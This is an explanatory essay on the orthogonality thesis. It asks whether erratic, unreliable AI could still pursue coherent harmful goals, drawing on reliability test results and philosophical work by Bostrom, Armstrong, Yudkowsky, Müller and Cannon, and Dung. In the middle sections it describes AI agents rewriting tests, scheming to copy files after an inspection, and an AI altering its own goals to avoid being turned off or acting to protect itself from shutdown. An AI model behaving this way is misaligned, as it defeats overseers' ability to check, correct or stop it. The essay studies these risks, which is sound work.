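# Orthogonality of intelligence and goals: would a flawed, unreliable AI still pursue coherent dangerous objectives?

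## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it underlies much of the worry that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system might pursue ends that are bad for people. A common reply comes from people who have seen AI systems miscount, contradict themselves and lose track of a task. They doubt that anything so erratic could pursue an aim, good or bad, for long enough to be dangerous.

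The doubt would matter less if reliability rose in step with ability, but it has not. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to Quanta Magazine, the 10,000 agents ran on a model that the public cannot use. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company describing this model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI's account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, says the agents found their proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it. Two months later, researchers at Google published the results of a test in which GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered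 some questions about such things as coffee mugs.

### A test made of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 simple tasks and three close variants of each, for 544 questions in all. One task is to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the color of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The researchers gave every question to each of 18 models six times, without tools, and compared two scores. One is the usual accuracy on a single try. The other, stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four versions of a task correctly on four runs each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

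On a single try the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On the stricter score they averaged 86%. A few of the results, in percent:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 (four versions, four tries each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
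| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 89.9 | 80.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Some fall is inevitable because small error rates compound. But if every answer from the top five models were an independent draw with their average accuracy of about 97%, all 16 would be right only about 60% of the time. The real figure is well above that, so the errors must be concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues trace roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on every run and half to questions that it failed on only some runs. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case because its scores for "at least once in four" and "four out of four" are almost the same, which means that on nearly every question it either always succeeded or always failed. "Unreliable" can therefore mean that a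 model is unable to do a particular easy task, or that it is able to do the task but sometimes fails.

These numbers overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had answered wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the collection was finished, though, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as an artifact of that choice. Human volunteers got 90.8% of the original tasks right on one attempt, but they did not take the 16-answer version. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of people and models on questions about images, found a less severe problem there. Of the 518 questions it found easy for people, all eleven strong models solved 261, and several models solved most of the rest. Only two questions were missed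 by nine or more models.

The weakness is also shrinking. The strict score rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between two consecutive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The argument that AI is safe because it is unreliable may not hold for long, though we can't tell from one improvement how reliable these systems will become.

AI agents' performance is also uneven on longer tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. The agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged".

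### How a language model comes to act

Most of the systems in question are language models, or agents with a language model at the center. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. A model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers feed it enormous amounts of text. The model predicts how each passage continues, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of text but isn't specialized for any particular task.

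Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program runs. Developers choose the texts and the scoring, but no one writes a goal into the model at either stage. What the finished system tends to pursue results from those choices and may not be what the developers intended.

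A model can answer the same question differently because of how it generates text. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. An unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest token, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models handle invented words, still found some variation between runs at zero in models it reached over the internet, although the answers should have been identical. When a model contradicts itself from one run to the next, its weights have not changed. This matters for the objection because inconsistent answers do not necessarily reflect a change of mind.

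An agent is a model plus software that acts on the model's output. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hours. Developers supply tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to work on, and the user states the task in ordinary words. One error can spoil everything that follows, but the agent also receives the results of its actions and can try to correct itself. Bengio and colleagues reported that in early 2026 leading systems were still bad at recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

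### Goals, tendencies and ways of going wrong

"Intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this debate. Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. In this sense, a burglar who studies a street for a week and picks the right night is as intelligent as a police officer who plans equally well to catch him. The definition leaves out wisdom and decency. Someone who considers them part of real intelligence can keep using the word that way and still ask this report's question about planning skill.

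A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, as a parent may want their children to be happy. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which people have no drive to fill in but complete to avoid trouble. Neither kind of goal requires feelings. Saying that an AI system has a goal is a claim, which may be false, about where its behavior tends to lead when circumstances change.

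Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model may be able to write a convincing forged letter yet refuse nearly every time someone asks for one. Misalignment is a system's propensity to act towards ends that its developers or users did not intend. A customer-service agent that talks people out of their complaints because closed cases count as successes is misaligned. If the same agent sends a refund late because it misread a date, it has only made a mistake, though the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

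The complaints agent's behavior is also close to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training or testing without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the standard example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests. Scheming is a stronger notion, which means covertly pursuing an unintended goal while appearing to comply. For example, an agent might follow every rule during an inspection, then copy confidential files once the inspection seems to be over.

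Evidence for these behaviors is uneven. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists reward hacking among the behaviors models have shown in experiments, sometimes in ways that look strategic rather than random. Persistent malign objectives, which are durable aims incompatible with human safety or control, are at the far end of the guide's scale. According to CSIS, studies have not demonstrated them in deployed frontier models.

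### Three things called coherence

Much of the argument over erratic AI turns on the word "coherent", which writers use for at least three properties.

Preference coherence means that a single ranking can describe an agent's choices. The usual test is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefer tea to water. Persistence means keeping to one aim through a long sequence of actions, including after setbacks. The remaining property concerns whether mistakes repeat in the same direction. Statisticians divide error into bias, which repeats, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a model with high bias keeps picking the same wrong option, while a model with high variance picks different options on different attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which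 gives this example, calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

A system can have any of these without the others. For example, a chess player may badly want to win but play erratically. Her preferences fit together, because in every game she prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. She is also persistent, and plays on for another two hours after losing her queen. But her blunders have no pattern. She leaves a knight undefended in one game and forgets the clock in the next. Someone who had only a list of her mistakes would find almost pure variance in it and might decide that she had no goal, though her opponents would know that she was trying to win.

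Other players combine these properties differently. One loses every game because he brings his queen out too early. His errors are nearly all bias, but they come from a bad habit, and he wants to win as much as she does. A player bribed to lose could produce the same series of defeats, and then the pattern would come from a goal. So we can't infer from repeated errors that an agent has the wrong goal, or from scattered errors that it has none. A player can also rank outcomes consistently but abandon the game after twenty moves. Another might prefer the Spanish opening to the Italian, the Italian to the Scotch and the Scotch to the Spanish, which no ranking can describe, and still persist to the end of every game.

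*Humanity's First Exam* bears on only part of this. Every question takes a single turn, so the results don't measure persistence, and they don't measure preferences either. The results on errors are also incomplete, because a model that fails a question six times may have given six different wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues did identify one kind of mistake with a clear direction. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. This is a bias, like bringing the queen out too early in chess, and can be explained without a hidden aim.

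### The objection in steps

The everyday objection roughly rests on three premises: current AI systems fail erratically, a system that fails erratically cannot hold a stable goal, and serious harm requires a stable goal. The conclusion is that these systems, and later ones built like them, are not dangerous in the way Bostrom feared. The test results support the first premise for now, with the qualifications above. The rest of the argument depends on three questions that people often answer together.

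The orthogonality thesis holds that high ability can go with bad goals. This is a claim about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which minds a given training method will produce. Training on human writing and human ratings might produce systems in which skill and decent values go together in practice, even if nothing requires this in principle. Bostrom made a related distinction when he noted that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal.

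*Does unreliability prevent stable goals?* The example of the erratic chess player shows that an unreliable agent can have stable goals, but not that every unreliable agent does. In a language model, the random draws that vary the answers might also vary the aims, so that the model pursues different goals on different runs. Hägele and colleagues point out that the familiar scenario, in which an AI system seizes power to pursue a wrong goal, assumes that the system stays coherent over a long series of actions. Researchers have to test whether real models do, and specify which kind of coherence they are measuring.

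*Does serious harm need stable goals?* Some kinds clearly do, such as a secret plan that takes months to carry out. Other kinds need no goal at all, and Hägele and colleagues compare failures in which variance dominates to industrial accidents. Reward hacking fits neither description well. An agent that rewrites its tests may pursue nothing beyond the end of the task, but every copy of the model has the same weights, so thousands of copies may take the same shortcut.

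## Does intelligence limit what an agent can want?

Bostrom qualified the orthogonality thesis with two phrases. "More or less" leaves room for exceptions, several of which he listed, and "in principle" limits the thesis to a claim about which agents could exist. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Nearly every point represents a possible agent, including a brilliant one whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

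His main argument is that intelligence, in his sense, includes searching for good plans, and such a search can serve any goal. A delivery company's route planner, for instance, predicts how long each route will take and picks the quickest. A programmer could change one line so that it picks the route with the most bridges. Its predictions would be just as accurate and its search just as thorough, even though the new goal is pointless. A planner of this kind works the same way whatever its scoring function U rewards. It predicts the outcome of each plan π, scores the outcome with U, and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

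This argument works best for software that has a separate scoring function. Trained neural networks and people have no separate function to change, so the argument needs more support for them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, criticizes Bostrom for offering no formal argument for the thesis and mostly defending it against objections. That is roughly true, but the objections are worth examining.

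### If beliefs alone could motivate

Suppose more intelligent agents hold more accurate beliefs, and beliefs about right and wrong motivate whoever holds them. Then a sufficiently intelligent agent would gain some goals and lose others just by learning more. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the second assumption, because he thought a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. For example, someone who believes the house is on fire runs outside because she also wants to live.

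Bostrom says Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis, but he doesn't rely on it. He gives three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to outweigh any motivation its beliefs produce. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it. Or someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires but could still pursue any given final goal.

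The blog post disputes all of these. It argues that moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, probably motivate strongly, so we can't simply assume a desire that overrides them. It also argues that skill at prediction seems to require accurate beliefs, so it would be odd for a superb predictor to miss the moral ones. Finally, it objects that the proposal about an alien system assumes the disputed claim that such a system could pursue any goal. This last objection seems right. The objection about overriding desires is weaker, because Bostrom needs only a possible agent, and plenty of people take bribes that they believe to be wrong. Whether there are moral facts for a predictor to miss is a separate dispute.

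### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about all his future experiences, except that he is indifferent to those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational.

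Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational, but replies that he could be irrational without being unintelligent. The thesis is about skill in planning, and the man can compare dentists, predict the traffic and arrive on time. He might be a counterexample if the thesis were about rationality in a fuller sense, which includes having sensible goals.

The blog post calls this reply a "dubious definitional game". It argues that the skills that make someone a great planner would also make indifference to Tuesdays impossible to keep up. The view has some appeal, because a planner who keeps undoing his own plans wastes effort, but nothing in the example shows that more intelligence would remove the preference. On Monday the man trades the headache for the root canal, and on Tuesday morning he badly wants to reverse the trade. He hasn't necessarily predicted anything wrongly. If he is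 clever, he manages the problem by foreseeing on Monday that he will change his mind and asking a stubborn friend to drive him to the dentist.

The practical worry remains whether or not intelligence limits what an agent can want. Bostrom notes that a system whose goals fail every test of good sense could still strongly influence the world.

### The exceptions, and why one of them matters for erratic AI

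A very simple mind can't hold a very complex goal, because the goal takes up memory. Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, gave animal examples in the discussion of her essay *The Obliqueness Thesis*. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have a social animal's values, and one that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. Bostrom also makes an exception for a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, since it might not stay intelligent for long.

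His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong says more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, for example because it would need twenty years to check what its goal is.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* considers whether high intelligence could rule out some goals if low intelligence rules out others. It might, but for a different reason. A simple mind can't have some goals because it lacks memory, and a more capable mind has more memory. For high intelligence to rule out a goal such as making paperclips, something about being intelligent would have to make that goal impossible to want.

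The important exception for unreliable systems concerns what it takes to have a goal. Bostrom writes that a set of motivations may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes" before the agent has them, meaning that they have to affect what it chooses. If an AI agent can repeat a company's instruction to "always put the customer first", but the instruction makes no difference to which refunds it grants, the agent doesn't have that goal.

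Armstrong suggests an informal test. An agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals. Imagine an agent that looks after a website. It restarts the server after a crash, deletes old logs when the disk fills up, and writes to the accounts department when the hosting bill is overdue. These actions have little in common except that each brings the website back. An agent that restarts the server during one outage and redesigns the logo during the next does much worse on the test.

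The test is too strict for unreliable agents if read literally. The erratic chess player would fail it, though she is trying to win. A better test is whether an agent heads back towards the same outcome after a mistake. If it does, an aim governs its choices and its slips only make it less effective, which in Bostrom's terms means less intelligent, so the thesis covers it. If no aim governs its choices for long, the thesis doesn't apply, because there is no final goal to pair with its intelligence.

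Erratic behavior in today's systems therefore can't refute the thesis, though it may show that some of them are outside its scope. Bostrom expected that integrating a goal with decisions would require processing power and perhaps intelligence, and AI systems are gaining both. More ability might turn a muddled system into one with a goal, but the exception doesn't indicate which goal it would have.

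### From ideal agents to ones that people could build

Armstrong argues for the thesis in three steps. He first considers AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. Since any measurable goal can serve as a reward signal, AIXI could pursue any measurable goal. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong then imagines an agent with similarly unlimited resources that tries to achieve its goal by designing an ordinary AI system, one that could exist in our world. If the design could succeed, then an ordinary system with that goal is possible. Anyone who denies this for some goal has to accept that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive would also fail to build an efficient system with that goal.

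Next he assumes that people can build AI of about human ability, and asks what goals it could have. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he thinks builders could copy any of them. Builders could also give an AI, as its final goal, something humans do only as a means to another goal. Someone with a gun to his head will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, and the threat doesn't make him less intelligent. A designer could combine the threat and the threatened worker in one system, which would then work hard at anything the threatening part could measure.

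Armstrong also suggests that adding noise to an agent, by flipping a few bits or introducing some bugs, would produce a new agent with new goals. The new agent would probably be less intelligent, but further improvement could restore its ability while undoing only some of the change in its goals. This is speculative, and a random fault could just as well leave a program that does nothing useful. But people who point to an AI system's flaws tend to assume that the flaws weaken its pursuit of any goal, and overlook the possibility that a flaw could give it a different one.

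Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable at the step to superhuman AI. The process that produces such a system might favor certain goals, so that every superintelligent system people could build would end up with one of a small set. Armstrong replies that the builders would have their own goals and would try to prevent this. His opponent has to believe that they would fail for the vast majority of goals, even with advance warning.

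He then imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers people's questions about the world. An agent of human ability with some goal G could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that best achieves G. Together, the two make a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must also think Oracles are impossible.

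The argument requires an Oracle that answers questions regardless of how the answers will be used, so a language model that refuses some requests doesn't qualify. But developers already build AI agents by the same general method. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. For those, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals.

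### Paperclips as a question of fact

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that aliens credibly promise us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. The work wouldn't be especially difficult for us. We would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce, look for plans that produce a lot, and remember to harvest food. An agent that wanted paperclips could ask the same questions without being paid. Yudkowsky describes such an agent as "constructed entirely out of is-questions", meaning questions of fact. It never considers the value of human life, so it has no mistaken opinion about it that someone could correct. Armstrong's Oracle shows that the answers can be turned into action by connecting whatever answers the questions to something that carries out the best plan.

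Yudkowsky separates a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak version says that a paperclip-making agent exists somewhere among all possible designs, because making paperclips is a feasible task. The strong version adds that the agent's design need not be twisted or inefficient, so having a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. (Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.) The strong version would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because it wasn't intelligent enough to see how pointless they are.

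Taylor rejects the strong version because she doubts that minds divide neatly into a part for facts and a part for values. As an agent learns more, the concepts in which it framed its goal may change. A medieval doctor whose goal was to balance his patients' four humors would find no exact equivalent of that goal in modern medicine. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that keeping the idea of a paperclip intact through every revision of physics would take effort, and that an agent with this burden might lose to rivals without it.

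It is unclear how heavy the burden would be. A student who learns that tables are mostly empty space still wants to eat dinner at a table. Yudkowsky accepts that special difficulties in holding on to a goal would count against the strong version, so his disagreement with his critics is partly factual. Such difficulties would not refute the weak version. The LessWrong essay concedes that version outright, and Taylor thinks that something like a paperclip maximizer is probably possible.

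### When others can see the goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give "weak" and "strong" another meaning in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a rule for scoring outcomes, like U above.) Their weak thesis is that for more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Their strong thesis is that the two are compatible in every environment. They offer a counterexample to the strong thesis but do not challenge the weak one.

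Miller and his coauthors describe an AI system that cares only about paperclips, reaches human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its own utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, and later makes the code easier for people to check. This serves its old goal, because it can't make paperclips if it is turned off. A less intelligent system might not have thought of this, so Miller and his coauthors count the case against the independence of intelligence and goals.

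A simpler example shows how an agent can benefit from having a goal that others can see. Two agents have to split $100, and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them would hate to accept less than $80, and the other can see this, the other will probably let it have $80. If both are like that, they won't agree and will get nothing.

Such a change makes sense only if it serves the old goal, the agent cares how others treat it, and the others can see at least part of its goal. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it has no need to bargain, and Miller and colleagues agree that the thesis holds in full in that case. But they expect that when many equally matched systems compete to survive, each will give up nearly all of its original goal in favor of whatever best influences the others.

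None of this implies that the new goals would be good for people. The journal version, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, has a narrower title, but one of its peer reviewers still worried that readers would cite it as a counterexample to orthogonality when arguing against AI risk.

### From possible to likely

Critics of the literature on AI risk charge that its writers defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility, then use it as a claim about likelihood. When challenged, these writers maintain only that a very capable AI system with terrible goals could exist, which is hard to deny. When they want to raise the alarm, they conclude that such a system is likely, or even almost certain, because goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of all possible goals. The word "orthogonal" makes the two claims easier to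 confuse, since in statistics it can mean "uncorrelated". If intelligence and goals were uncorrelated, we could infer nothing about what a system wants from how capable it is.

Even if good goals are a tiny part of all possible goals, that doesn't by itself make it almost certain that an AI will have a bad one. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but we don't expect a publisher's next book to be gibberish, because publishers don't choose strings at random. Developers don't choose goals at random either, so to estimate the chance of a bad goal, we would need to know what goals their methods tend to produce.

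The charge fits the way people use the thesis better than it fits the original texts. Yudkowsky writes that the thesis "says nothing about" whether a human researcher would want to build a paperclip maker or a nice AI. Armstrong thinks it matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But the original texts are not always careful. Armstrong's "extremely little constraint" could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or it could make the much larger claim that intelligence is hardly any guide to goals. Bostrom also remarks that it would be easier to create an AI system that counts sand than one with human-like values. His argument about searching for plans doesn't support this claim about what is easy to build. He made the claim in 2012, before developers trained large language models on human writing.

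Critics sometimes confuse whether a scenario is possible with whether it is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence and values are entirely separate. That may be a reason to think the scenarios unlikely, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that they be possible.

Intelligence alone doesn't show that a system's goals are decent. The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how likely a real system is to have any given goal, or that a particular system has a final goal at all. An agent that works on a proof for days may want the proof itself, may want it as a means to something else, or may want nothing and simply produce the kind of output that scored well in training, and it could write the same proof in each case.

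## Would a very intelligent system recognise that its goals are bad?

A system could start out with a terrible goal and reason its way to a better one. People sometimes do this. Someone raised to believe that revenge is a duty, for example, may give up that belief after years of thought. If very intelligent systems would do the same, the goals they got from training would matter much less. Critics of the orthogonality thesis have two main arguments for expecting this, one based on moral facts and the other on the meaning of "intelligence".

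### The argument from moral knowledge

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. The argument builds on it as follows:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. Whoever grasps a moral fact is moved to act on it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would act morally, and would give up a goal such as filling the world with paperclips.

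Defenders of the argument often compare morality to mathematics. A system able to take over the world would presumably know calculus, which it can't learn by observation alone. If it can discover mathematical facts by thinking, they argue, it may be able to discover moral facts the same way. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and AI systems will agree on values, and an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the right ones even if its designers want something else. But the paper also points out that people can break moral laws, though they can't break physical ones. An agent could therefore know the moral law and still break it.

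The behaviour of scientists under the Nazis is weak evidence that intelligence leads to moral insight. In a summary of his paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria left and spoke out against Hitler, and Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. But the regime had dismissed many of these scientists for being Jewish, so they didn't need unusual insight to see what was wrong with it.

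A reader can take the argument seriously without finding it conclusive. Someone who thought each of the three premises had an independent 80% chance of being true would put the chance of all three being true at about 51%. That would be a good reason to stop treating the orthogonality thesis as obvious, but not to stop worrying.

### Where the critics stop it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that there are moral facts of the kind the argument requires. He calls the three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because the argument depends on all three and philosophers dispute each of them.

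Other critics can accept that moral facts exist but doubt that intelligence is enough to find them. A mistake in mathematics often leads to a contradiction, which a careful reasoner can notice. But a set of bad values may contain no contradiction, so a mind that started with them could reflect indefinitely without rejecting them. Defenders reply that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as make existing beliefs more consistent. They think someone could come to see, just by reflecting, that pain on a Tuesday is as bad as pain on any other day.

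The premise about motivation is the most contested. Internalists hold that moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation. Externalists think the connection depends on something else, such as a desire to be a good person, which most people happen to have and a machine might lack. Anyone who shares Hume's view that motivation requires a desire will also want to know which desire the machine has. Dung's paper reports a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41% internalism and 45% externalism. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

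Most internalists also make a weaker claim than the argument needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that understanding what morality requires produces an overriding motive. A depressed person may sincerely judge that she should keep a promise and still stay in bed. Similarly, a system with a weak moral motive and a much stronger motive to make paperclips would go on making paperclips. Some internalists add that moral judgment motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and we have no reason to assume that a paperclip maximizer is psychologically normal.

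According to Yudkowsky, the version of internalism that contradicts the orthogonality thesis is "universalist moral internalism", the view that what is right must, by definition, motivate every being that understands it. He notes that modern philosophers usually mean something more modest by internalism, namely that when I call an action right, part of my claim is that it motivates *me*.

### What a definition can't do

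Dung grants that a strong form of internalism is true, that there are moral facts, and that a superintelligent system would know them. He still denies that the system would have to behave morally, because he thinks the argument for that conclusion rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism is about.

His explanation starts with the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. An example would be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but never feels any need to follow it. Internalists usually accept that people could behave like this, but they deny that the professor is making real moral judgments. On one account, such people use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge that his crime was wrong.

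Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what intelligence will cause an agent to want. Similarly, the definition of "vegetarian" excludes people who eat steak, but it doesn't prevent anyone from eating it. If a superintelligent system said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting."

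A defender could answer that the argument doesn't depend on definitions, because understanding what pain is like may actually change what a mind wants, just as a night in a hospital can change how someone votes on health care. This version is better, but it is a psychological claim about all possible minds, and it needs its own evidence, which the popularity of internalism among philosophers doesn't provide.

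Even if moral knowledge can change a system's goals, the system might avoid acquiring it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay mostly about people's values in the far future, suggests that people might prefer not to learn moral facts that would make them act against their own interests. Some people already avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to be killed and knows the pill would lead him to kill. A paperclip maximizer that expected moral philosophy to change it in a similar way would have the same reason to avoid the subject. It would have to foresee the danger before learning too much, but a superintelligent system is expected to be good at foresight.

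Finally, a system that discovered the true morality might not be safe for us. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A perfectly moral system would then try to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains probably don't, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggested, as a compromise, that we give up almost the entire accessible universe and keep the Milky Way for ourselves.

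### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

The other argument doesn't openly rely on moral facts. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual case for existential risk, here the risk that AI will lead to human extinction. It has two premises:

- Premise 1: Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
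- Premise 2: An AI system could have any goal, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: So there is an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In Premise 1 it means general intelligence, which is human intelligence but more of it, and includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. In Premise 2 it has Bostrom's narrow sense, which they call instrumental intelligence. They mark the difference with subscripts:

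- Premise 1*: Superintelligent<sub>g</sub> AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control.
- Premise 2*: An AI system could have any goal, however intelligent<sub>i</sub> it is.
- Conclusion*: So there is an existential risk from superintelligent<sub>g,i</sub> AI.

In this form, the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses, general and instrumental. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't fix this, because Premise 2 would then cover only part of what the system can do.

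The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both meanings. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of time. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in each premise, a system that greatly exceeds human abilities should be able to do this too. Anyone who thinks it couldn't, or wouldn't, needs to explain why.

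If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in each premise, then AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, has plenty of it in its own field. It threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to take the wider world into account, including the switch that turns it off. Müller and Cannon think a dangerous AI would need to be like a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war, rather than a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order.

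Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program called AlphaGo+++. Writers on AI risk expect it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or to realize that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a system that can think this broadly about how to win would not also ask whether its goal is any good.

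They also consider defending the orthogonality thesis by assuming that no goal is better than any other, which would leave a system nothing to find out by reflecting on its goals. They reply that anyone who relies on this assumption should state it and argue for it. Yudkowsky denies that the thesis needs the assumption. A paperclip maximizer considers only questions of fact, so we can't learn from its behavior whether one goal is better justified than another.

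### Häggström's reply

Häggström, replying to Müller and Cannon, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A Go program that takes its off switch into account is still searching for ways to win. The example of the general fits this reading well, because she gives up a battle to win the war and doesn't need to ask whether her side deserves to win.

Dung agrees that a superintelligent system could think about its final goal, and might do so fairly often. If it exceeds people in nearly every domain of interest, it must also exceed them in ethical reasoning. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard of comparison. If a paperclip maximizer considers protecting ecosystems instead, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it compares the options by how many paperclips each would produce. It will therefore nearly always keep its present goal. Similarly,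 someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to start wanting the other team to win, because they might then join that team.

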